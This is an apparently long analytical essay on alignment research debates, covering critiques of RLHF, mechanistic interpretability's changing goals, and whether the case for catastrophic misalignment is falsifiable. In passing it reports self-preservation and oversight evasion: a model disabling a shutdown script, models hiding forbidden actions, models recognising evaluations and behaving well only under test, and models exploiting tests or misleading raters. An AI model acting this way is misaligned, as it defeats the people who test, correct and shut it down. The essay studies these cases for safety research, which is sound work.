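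One reader worried that the post's careful arguments for its safer opinions would make the more contentious ones look better supported than they were. Shlegeris replied that he had not intended that kind of motte-and-bailey. The format helps his defence, since a reader can accept one answer and reject the next.

The claim that there is no compelling alternative is more open to dispute. One commenter suggested training an AI to achieve precisely specified goals inside a simulation. People would look at the results and change the goals if they disliked what they saw, so the AI would never be rewarded directly for impressing them. Another commenter replied that nobody knows how to specify most of what people care about, and that this problem led researchers to use human feedback.

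### What the critics attacked

Casper and colleagues focus on RLHF as a way to make released products safe, and they divide its problems into two groups. Better methods could fix the "tractable" problems, such as careless raters. Developers could overcome the "fundamental" ones only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. These include people's inability to judge difficult work and the ease with which a model can mislead them.

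This critique is fair even if nobody promised that RLHF would be a full solution. Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards, and OpenAI had said much the same about the limits of human judgement a year earlier. But the word "fundamental" can mislead readers who, like Shlegeris, count AI-assisted evaluation as RLHF, because a method that overcame people's inability to judge hard tasks might still be RLHF by that definition.

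Critics of RLHF with AI assistance also need to argue that the assistance will be too weak or will itself mislead people. In OpenAI's experiment, a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws. The same improvement in the example of the two summaries would raise the share of raters who notice the error from 30% to 45%. That is still less than half, so the reward model would still favour the flawed summary, by 0.20 points. If the share rose to 60%, the reward model would favour the accurate one. OpenAI also listed as a limitation that assistance might amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant. A critic who develops either point is attacking a plan that OpenAI actually had, but whether the plan fails depends on how good the assistance becomes.

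*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a 2024 forum post, argues against optimists who think RLHF has shown that alignment is "quite tractable". It names none of them, so it comes close to attacking a hollow man, though the 2022 forum thread shows that some people thought along these lines. The post predicts that AI systems will eventually fight one another without restraint. People would then be too slow to give feedback and too confused to judge whether an attack had hit the right target. The winner might be a scammer's AI that nobody had tried to align.

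If that prediction is right, RLHF with unaided people is useless when it matters most, but so is nearly every other method that relies on human supervision. The argument about the scammer also applies to any safety technique that people can decline to use. One commenter doubted that Christiano and others had ever meant RLHF to give an AI the right values, and suspected that the disagreement wasn't really about RLHF. That seems correct. The main disagreement is over whether unrestrained conflict between AIs is coming, and the post criticizes a mood among optimists more than any developer's plan.

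The post also argues that RLHF hides problems that researchers could otherwise study. Christiano had answered this objection the year before, writing that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them on the judgements of weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of models that fool people. The post spends little more than a sentence on the point and doesn't address his reply. Its title is also hard to defend, since the post concedes that someone else would probably have invented RLHF anyway.

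### Selling models as "aligned"

Critics have a stronger case when they object to how companies talk about their products. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, the models developed by Ouyang and colleagues, the default for its paying customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described them as "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". The models did improve on GPT-3. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

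Critics who say OpenAI called InstructGPT fully aligned are wrong. The announcement described the models as "far from fully aligned or fully safe" and warned that training a model to follow instructions may also make it easier to misuse. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in any broader sense. Those contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

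The word "alignment" still implied more than the results supported. On the day of the announcement, Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, wrote in Fortune that the company had reported significant progress on making AI do what people want. That was accurate for a chatbot, but a reader who had heard of "the alignment problem" as a danger from superhuman machines could easily have taken it as news about that danger. OpenAI wrote in August that aligning its products was much easier than aligning AGI, because people could supervise most of the tasks and the models weren't smarter than people.

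Christiano accepted this criticism, at least as it applied to research. He wrote that people should reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and that each project needed its own argument that it addressed an important failure. So critics can fairly object to how companies used the word "aligned", as long as they also report the companies' caveats.

### The commercial argument

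Many critics of RLHF object mainly that it made AI profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Christiano that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano thought that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would soon have noticed how good language models had become anyway. Their disagreement narrowed when they compared estimates of how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of advanced AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka thought it was closer to eight to sixteen.

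Either view could be right, regardless of what anyone claimed about RLHF as a safety method. A technique can be a sensible step towards alignment and still do harm by speeding up the AI race, so evidence on one question doesn't settle the other.

### What "RLHF" meant by 2026

By 2026 companies had added a lot to the 2022 procedure. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model rates the answers, often using written principles such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers, for example by running code against tests. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote that most computing power now goes to these two methods and to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, with RLHF far behind. Companies no longer publish enough detail for outsiders to know the exact mix.

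The old objection still applies to these methods in a different form. A program that checks answers avoids the mistakes people make when they are tired or flattered, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers, and a model can learn to exploit a badly written test. With AI feedback, people don't have to judge each answer, but they have to write the principles and decide whether the rating model applies them properly.

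A dispute in 2026 showed how far the meaning of "RLHF" had shifted. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The blogger put the chance that doing "RLHF hard enough" would avoid catastrophic misalignment at 70%. Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that RLHF might not play a meaningful part in building superintelligence. He also argued that RLHF teaches a model to say what its raters want to hear, and wrote that if slaveholders had used it, their AI would have learned to argue for slavery.

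The commenter 1a3orn then pointed out that the blogger had been using "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms confirmed this with the blogger and added a correction to the essay. He thought the blogger should have been more precise, but admitted that he could have asked. Another reader defended the original reply because the blogger had not used the shorthand consistently. This defense has some merit, because the blogger argued in part that rewarding an AI for doing what people like turns it into a creature they like, which describes RLHF in the narrow sense.

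Harms's example of the slaveholders is a good argument against training on raters' approval alone, but it doesn't answer the blogger's wider claim. Harms began to answer that claim by arguing that an AI trained on written principles is only as good as the principles, and that writing them means taking positions on hard questions in moral philosophy. 1a3orn objected that an AI can be safe to use without having solved ethics, and that behaving better than the people it replaced would be good enough. Harms thought the standard should be higher for a system that might acquire great power.

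In this case the optimistic view had a real proponent, a blogger who had given current methods a 70% chance of being enough but had not built any of them. Harms had argued against RLHF by pointing out that Claude, perhaps the best-behaved model, was trained with less of it than many earlier models. But if "RLHF" now means current methods in general, Claude's good behaviour supports the blogger's view, unless Harms is right that today's models only seem friendly because they are too weak to do much damage.

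## Mechanistic interpretability and its changing theories of impact

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have offered many accounts of how explaining a network's inner computations would make AI safer. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, listed 20 of them, including that understanding today's networks would help people predict what future ones will do, and that looking inside a model could reveal whether it was deceiving people. By the end of 2026, Nanda's team and Anthropic's interpretability team had both publicly moved away from full understanding as their main goal.

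### Twenty theories and a critic

In 2023 a post on the Alignment Forum attacked nearly every theory on Nanda's list. The critic's main complaint was that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The critic expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, much of the detection would have relied on ordinary prompting.

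The critic also doubted that interpretability helps with prediction, because researchers usually discover a surprising behaviour by testing a model and only then look inside for the cause. For example, language models suddenly get better at copying repeated sequences at a certain point in training, which researchers can see by regularly giving them random sequences to copy. Interpretability research showed that components called induction heads appear at the same time. This is interesting, but it didn't help anyone predict the improvement.

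The critic's argument about deception relied on Evan Hubinger's ladder of eight levels of interpretability. Only the top two levels would help against a deceptive model, and the critic judged that the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. It might behave well because people are watching, and make no plan to seize power until it gets a chance.

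Another target was "enumerative safety", which means listing every concept a network represents and checking for dangerous ones. A part of a network that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting guns. The critic thought the danger lay in how the parts combine, and accused Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, of proposing the same doomed plan in terms of circuits. But Olah had presented *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) as an informal note about what might become possible if researchers first overcame a basic obstacle, which makes it hard to accuse him of a false promise.

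The critic admitted that some ideas in the post had no supporters and that many of its claims were deliberately overstated to start a discussion. Part of the post therefore attacks a hollow man, though the critic was open about this. The objections about prediction and deception are better founded, because the critic quoted both theories from Nanda's list.

Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its applications. He thought a more principled understanding of deep learning was reason enough to do the work. This is a good argument for letting curious people follow their interests, but it applies equally well to any basic research, including research that led nowhere. It also leaves out the claim that interpretability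 will help in time, which matters because alignment researchers, unlike Galileo, are worried about a deadline.

Christopher Potts defends the field's practical record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by listing cases in which it led to better AI. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier's decisions to build a record-setting classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for a type of language model. These examples show that interpretability can be useful, but they are an awkward defence of its safety value, since the 2023 critic had listed helping to build more capable AI among its possible harms.

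### Is a list of twenty harder to refute?

A critic who disproves one theory of impact still faces nineteen others. Whether this gives proponents an unfair advantage depends on how the theories are related. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the twenty has a 5% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If fifteen then turn out to be wrong, the chance that at least one of the remaining five is right is still 23%.

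But most of the theories on such a list depend on researchers being able to break a network into parts that people can understand. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they can, in which case each theory has an independent 20% chance of being right, and that if they can't, every theory is wrong. Each theory still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the twenty is right is only about 25%. If fifteen turn out to be wrong, the chance that any of the remaining five is right falls below 1%, because the failures also make the shared assumption less likely.

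A long list of theories of impact therefore protects an agenda from criticism only if the theories are independent, or if proponents treat each failure as an isolated accident. Critics can test the assumption the theories share instead of arguing against all twenty separately. Proponents did much of this testing themselves in 2024 and 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders

The basic obstacle Olah had in mind is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a model with two neurons has to represent cats, taxes and rain. It can give each concept its own combination of activity, such as (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. The first neuron responds to all three, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone what the model is representing. This works as long as few texts are about two of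 the concepts at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the model's activations, the list of numbers x that its neurons produce at some point in a text, and approximates them as a sum of "features" from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed combination of neurons, and each f, which can't be negative, is the strength of that feature in the text. In a standard version, training minimizes

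(size of the error in x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once, and λ sets how strong this effect is. People, or another AI, then look at the texts that activate each feature and name it. Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is about 3% of them or less.

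Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on this technique. The team at first measured progress by how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the activations for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful, and the team later said it had learned little in the first six months.

### The prediction about sparse probes

The team then tried using the features in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A dense linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, while a sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features. The team predicted that sparse probes would work better on new kinds of data. For example, if the harmful requests in the training data were longer than the harmless ones, a dense probe might learn to detect length instead of harm. A probe built from a few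 meaningful features should be less likely to rely on such a coincidence.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the outcome in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on kinds of jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

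The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Single-feature probes could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar requests, but were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes also did worse when they were given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

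This was a good test by Lakatos's standard, because the team predicted something that users of the rival method had no reason to expect. Its one weakness was that the dense probes were already nearly perfect, so the sparse probes could not have beaten them by much. The sparse probes could still have matched them, but they performed worse.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested sparse probes under harder conditions, where a better method could show an advantage: scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The sparse probes did not consistently beat the baselines under any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result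 more credible. In one partial exception, another group found that sparse probes seemed better at detecting personal information, though they were outperformed on English-only data.

It is less clear how much of the blame should go to interpretability as a whole. One researcher concluded from results like these that a task a simple baseline can do was never good evidence for autoencoders. The same researcher also drew a lesson about the whole agenda, that tasks on which any interpretability method beats the baselines are rarer than people thought. Smith and colleagues announced only that they were giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

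### A target for 2027

A month later, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* was much more optimistic. It compared the goal to an MRI scan that would show a model's flaws, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027".

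The 2027 target is a goal, and a company can miss a goal without having made a false prediction. Amodei's forecast was more cautious: he "would bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. A critic who says in 2028 that Amodei predicted success by 2027 will be attacking a strawman. But setting the goal several years earlier than the forecast date also lets the company sound urgent without risking much. The goal's reference to "most model problems" has no fixed meaning until someone lists the problems.

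Amodei's main evidence was progress in tracing circuits. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. He also described an experiment in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools. This experiment is more relevant to the target, but it shows only that the tools can help, not that they find most problems or that the teams needed them.

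In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field rested on a mistaken assumption, because large models are complex systems and nobody should expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, prefers to start from patterns spread across many neurons. The article's subtitle claims that mechanistic interpretability "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior", which is too strong even on the evidence of practitioners disappointed with the field. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders to discover that models internally represent whether they know facts about a given person, and a related tool to show that models plan ahead.

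The article also shows how a report of someone else's change in priorities can become exaggerated. The version on the AI Frontiers website begins by correctly reporting that DeepMind researchers were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders. The newsletter version instead reports that Google DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability itself, which nobody there had announced.

The same month, Nanda withdrew one of the theories on the 2022 list. He had thought it plausible that researchers could detect deception just by examining random bits of a model. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he wrote that interpretability's problems did not look qualitatively easier than those of testing a model from the outside, though he still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several. Two leading proponents were saying nearly opposite things within weeks of each other,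 but they worked for different companies, so neither was retreating from the other's claim.

### DeepMind's change of course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025), the DeepMind team went further and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They were disappointed by their own and others' progress, and noted that the error in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. They also saw new opportunities, because models had begun to behave in ways that earlier researchers could only imagine, such as detecting when they were being tested.

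In their main example, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical option to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on one suggesting a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

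The 8% may not be the model's true rate. Nanda and colleagues point out that the subtracted vector might contain something related to misbehaviour, so removing it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. They don't think this happened, but they list it as something to check. Either way, the 0% was no longer believable, and Anthropic needed to know that before releasing the model.

It is less obvious whose argument this success supports. The 2023 critic had said that people could do better without interpretability, yet Nanda and colleagues could not think of another method likely to beat this one. But the critic had also doubted that such "steering vectors" count as interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as producing falsifiable explanations of the causal mechanisms in a network, and subtracting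 a vector does not produce such an explanation. Nanda and colleagues agree that the project was not mechanistic interpretability, but say that the field's practitioners were well placed to do it. They also say that in 2024 they would "certainly have predicted" that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier, but the autoencoders did not beat a vector made from one pair of prompts.

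In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said, in ruder words, that ambitious reverse engineering was basically useless when he explained what had solved the problem with Sonnet. The written post says that ambitious work is not useless and should continue as one bet among several. Quoting only the talk would therefore misstate the team's position, but the team's defenders can't deny that Nanda made the remark.

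### Proxy tasks and time limits

The new approach is meant to stop researchers from fooling themselves. They choose a goal that would help AGI go well, such as keeping models from acting differently when tested, and then a proxy task they can measure on a current model. They pick a task whose results would change their minds about whether they were getting closer to the goal. In one such task, researchers gave a model a secret objective, and others had to find it without being told what it was.

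Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that detects only thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss every careful liar. In the experiment with the secret goal, the searchers' data included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the job was a clever text search.

Researchers may also begin with open-ended exploration, but only for a limited time. The team aims for two weeks, then looks for a proxy task that confirms the finding. A group that wants to continue without a proxy task should set a second time limit and not extend it. In any project, researchers should try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing its task came first. After the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took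 priority, the model always complied. As the critic of 2023 would have expected, the team did not need to examine the model's internals.

Nanda and colleagues' rules allow explorers to pick the proxy task after they have their finding, but passing a task chosen then is much weaker evidence than passing one chosen beforehand. If a researcher can choose among 20 tasks, and a worthless finding has a 5% chance of passing each by luck, it will pass at least one 64% of the time. The time limits also apply to single projects, so a team could abandon one project after another without ever having to ask whether the whole approach was working.

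Hendrycks thanked Nanda in a comment and added, "Most people pivot quietly." He also called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Hendrycks can cite his own record, since he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems and criticized it in later posts. But the omission was a vague forecast that didn't specify which test would fail.

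### Ngo and Shah

Ngo objected to the new approach for the same reason he had objected to the 2023 critique. He argued that demanding a theory of impact, and a payoff within ten years, will steer researchers away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also complained that almost the whole field had given up on solving alignment and was trying to write persuasive memos for politicians.

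Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, answered that some people believe many modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that most progress happens that way and that not everyone thinks people must understand intelligence from first principles to survive.

Ngo and Shah each learned during the exchange that they had overstated the other's view. Ngo did not think everyone would die without deep understanding. He put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, which surprised Shah. Ngo changed "almost the entire field" to "most of the field" and clarified that pragmatic interpretability was not a central example of his complaint. He then distinguished between work aimed at political results, engineering that makes models safer, and science that explains why they are safe. He wanted more of the science, partly because good science would let people know in advance that a method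 would work.

Shah and Ngo still had a real disagreement about engineering without deep understanding. Shah thinks it reduces risk on balance, even though any part of it might backfire. Ngo isn't confident that most of it does more good than harm, and counts mechanistic interpretability among the few kinds of safety work that seem robustly good. No result from DeepMind's proxy tasks would settle this, because the two disagree about how valuable success on such tasks is.

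The DeepMind team gives a more modest answer to the point about Newton, accepting that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should continue it. But the team expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it. This is a claim about how researchers are divided between kinds of work, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

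### The case for staying ambitious

Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argued for continuing to aim at full understanding. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He compared understanding a model's mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see everything at once and discover several false assumptions, rather than print a few values and guess at what is wrong. He argued that this matters most when two explanations, such as an honest model and a scheming one, predict the same behaviour. He also argued that a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

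Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values derived from their explanation and see whether the network still performs as well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of this test. Proponents are rarely this frank in print, and critics can now track whether the score improves.

Interpretability research has made progress on weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it trained these models from scratch to have few connections, and Gao accepts that this approach can't scale to the most capable models. The group hopes to build a fully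 interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to build an interpretable equivalent of the next model.

One commenter asked what "fully understand" means. If it means that a person can hold the whole model in mind, the commenter argued, it is impossible. If it means answering any question about the model given enough time, it is still impossible, because something elsewhere in the network might always invalidate the answer. If it only means giving sturdier answers than the pragmatists can, the commenter saw no reason to keep calling it ambitious. The commenter, not Gao, proposed these successively weaker definitions, so they do not show Gao retreating. Gao had conceded from the start that there was no watertight definition and that full understanding might not be possible.

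Gao's case is strongest as science. It gives a reason to think understanding would be valuable, but doesn't estimate whether it will arrive before the systems that make it necessary. Another forum post, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, raises the opposite problem for the pragmatists. Full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, whereas pragmatic work seems only to improve other people's safety plans somewhat. The pragmatists have made their theory of impact easier to believe by claiming less, and Nanda would probably accept the post's description of their work, since he said in the talk that interpretability is no silver bullet but can help other areas.

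### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that the compromise is unstable. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to judge projects both by how much researchers learn about a model and by how far they move a safety metric. But studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and the results have to compete with those of easier methods that don't require this. The paper predicts that projects will survive if they moved the metric, even if researchers learned nothing about the model.

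The critic's example is a method called NLA, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model might mention things that aren't in the activation. A monitor built on NLA could therefore report that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't. The critic concludes that the method fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safeguard.

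This underrates the DeepMind team's proposal. Nanda and colleagues say that a proxy task can be a prediction about what will happen if someone changes the model in a certain way, so understanding can prove useful by producing correct predictions. Comparing interpretability with cheaper methods is also fair, since a company that wants a safe model should use whatever works. The worry about which projects survive is still reasonable. Nanda and colleagues want to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by how much it helps on tasks, and Gao's small circuits would do badly by that measure for years even if Gao is right.

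### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey (December 3, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

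Lindsey first gives reasons why interpretability is needed. Like Pachocki at OpenAI, Lindsey worries that models' written reasoning will reveal less of what they are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and researchers need to find out why. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help Anthropic anticipate how training will affect its models' alignment.

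These are good reasons to want interpretability that works now. But an outsider can't infer from them how the older agenda was going, because a company would want to investigate such incidents whether its long-term research was going well or had stalled. Nanda's team made progress easier to judge by naming the prediction that had failed.

### What was learning and what was retreat

Lakatos would count a change as progress if it led researchers to expect something new and some of those expectations came true. DeepMind's reversal on sparse autoencoders meets the first condition. The team replaced a broad hope with a narrower claim, that autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what to look for but do worse than simpler tools when they do. If that is right, autoencoders should beat the simpler tools at finding unexpected flaws in a model. Most of the evidence so far comes from discoveries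 that predate the claim, so it still needs a fresh test.

Dropping the goal of full reverse engineering is a different kind of change, because that goal belonged to the agenda's hard core. By abandoning it, the team left one research programme for another. The team gave up the larger claim in public and has not gone back to it, so this was not a motte-and-bailey retreat. It would become one if the team later presented successes with steering vectors as evidence that people were close to understanding models, or used the old promise to recruit for the new work. The name "interpretability" makes that easy to do by accident, although Nanda and colleagues call the name unimportant. A funder who reads that interpretability fixed a broken safety test may well think of the MRI scan.

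Gao has stayed with the old programme but changed its protective belt by training sparser models when ordinary ones proved too tangled. The smaller circuits are a real gain. Gao guesses that researchers can extend the technique to explain existing models, but that prediction could still fail.

Anthropic's team, which now plans 6 to 18 months ahead, may still meet Amodei's target, perhaps with methods that have little to do with decomposing a model into parts. If it does, Anthropic should say which methods found the problems and how many of them ordinary testing would have found. Missing the target would be excusable, since Amodei's own bet allowed until 2035, but it would be embarrassing if Anthropic then adopted a new definition of "most model problems" that happened to match whatever its tools can detect.

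## Whether the case for catastrophic misalignment makes predictions that could fail

Much of the urgency behind interpretability, RLHF and assistance games comes from an argument that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI have made the best-known version, and they are very confident in it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April 1, 2022, a co-founder of MIRI announced, ostensibly as a joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity". Critics complain that nothing observed before the catastrophe could count against the argument.

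One can treat the argument as a research programme in Lakatos's sense, although it forecasts a danger rather than offering a solution. Its hard core is the claim that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would pursue goals fatal to people. The protective belt includes the claims that training controls an AI's goals only loosely, that human values are too complicated for an AI to acquire by luck, and that a dangerous AI would behave well while it was weak. The last claim protects the core most, because it leads people to expect friendly models today whether or not the core is true.

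### Barnett and Yudkowsky

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers somewhat less pessimistic. He separated two problems. The first is to specify what people value, by producing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is to make an AI care about that function. Barnett claimed that MIRI had described both as hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, and it generally did what they meant rather than what they literally said.

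Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into its preferences. But Barnett had already written in the post that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and had called the contrary claim a strawman, so Yudkowsky was answering a mistake that other people make. Barnett conceded a year later that his careless wording had made the misreading predictable.

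### What the older texts support

In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a person in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device called an Outcome Pump, which makes a specified outcome happen. The person asks for the mother to be far from the building's centre, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the person forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality".

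The Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't accept instructions in English, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand its user. Yudkowsky later explained that the essay was about how much information must go into a system's preferences, and used 13,333 yes-or-no answers as a stand-in for the amount. He added that he doesn't claim in the essay that this is difficult, and the essay is compatible with people typing the answers in.

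This account describes the story fairly but takes too narrow a view of its role. The essay calls the pump a genie and also discusses more intelligent ones, and for years people used it to explain why alignment is hard. The other old texts that Barnett quotes are more direct.

| Text | What it claims | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care" | A superintelligence will come to understand people's values and still act on the flawed goal its programmers wrote | Yudkowsky on understanding, Barnett on specification |
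| Soares, paper on value learning, 2016 | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | Barnett |
| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | Developers must build an AI to pursue the intended goals, since working them out is not enough. They can't realistically write those goals out in code, but an AI might learn them from data | Both |
| Soares, talk, 2017 | Most of the critical work is designing a good way to learn values and connecting the AI's decisions to the result | Barnett |
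| Arbital, page on identifying values | A central foreseen difficulty is that human values are complex | Barnett |

The record therefore refutes the claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence not to understand people. It also counts against Yudkowsky's claim in the same discussion that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences and not predictions. Some ambiguity remains because, in the designs MIRI had in mind, an AI would maximize whatever function its programmers gave it, so specifying the values and instilling them were nearly the same job.

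### Whether the timing mattered

A commenter called gallabytes charged that Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts only once it was superintelligent, or very slightly before. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said this had changed some of their views. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

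MIRI's defenders replied that the remark was about the speed of progress, not the difficulty of alignment. Its author had compared the step to the few decades between chess programs that could make legal moves and ones that beat grandmasters, so the forecast may still come true. The expectation about language clearly failed. Nobody in the discussion found a text in which Yudkowsky said that early understanding would have made him hopeful, but another pessimist on the forum described late understanding as one of the main reasons to expect doom.

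A failed auxiliary claim weakens the core claim only if it was a reason to believe the core, which is why the dispute over old essays matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2015 thought there was a 70% chance that AI would grasp human values too late for anyone to use that understanding. That person put the chance of catastrophe at 80% in that case and 50% otherwise, or 71% overall. After GPT-4, the estimate should fall to 50%, the figure for AI grasping human values in time. Someone who had said 80% in both cases needn't change anything. Yudkowsky says he was in the second position, but he didn't write down both numbers at the time, so outsiders can't check.

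### Whether early understanding helps

If a language model can judge outcomes, perhaps developers can simply tell a more powerful AI to do whatever the model approves of. One commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is an equally short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

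A defender of MIRI's view argued that an AI's beliefs should be easier to get right than its preferences. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, which training corrects, but an AI with the wrong preferences can be just as good at physics. The commenter 1a3orn replied that this depends on what developers reward. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalizes a wrong preference as much as a false belief. The defender then imagined an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its trainers will help. It would score as well as an AI that really wanted to please them.

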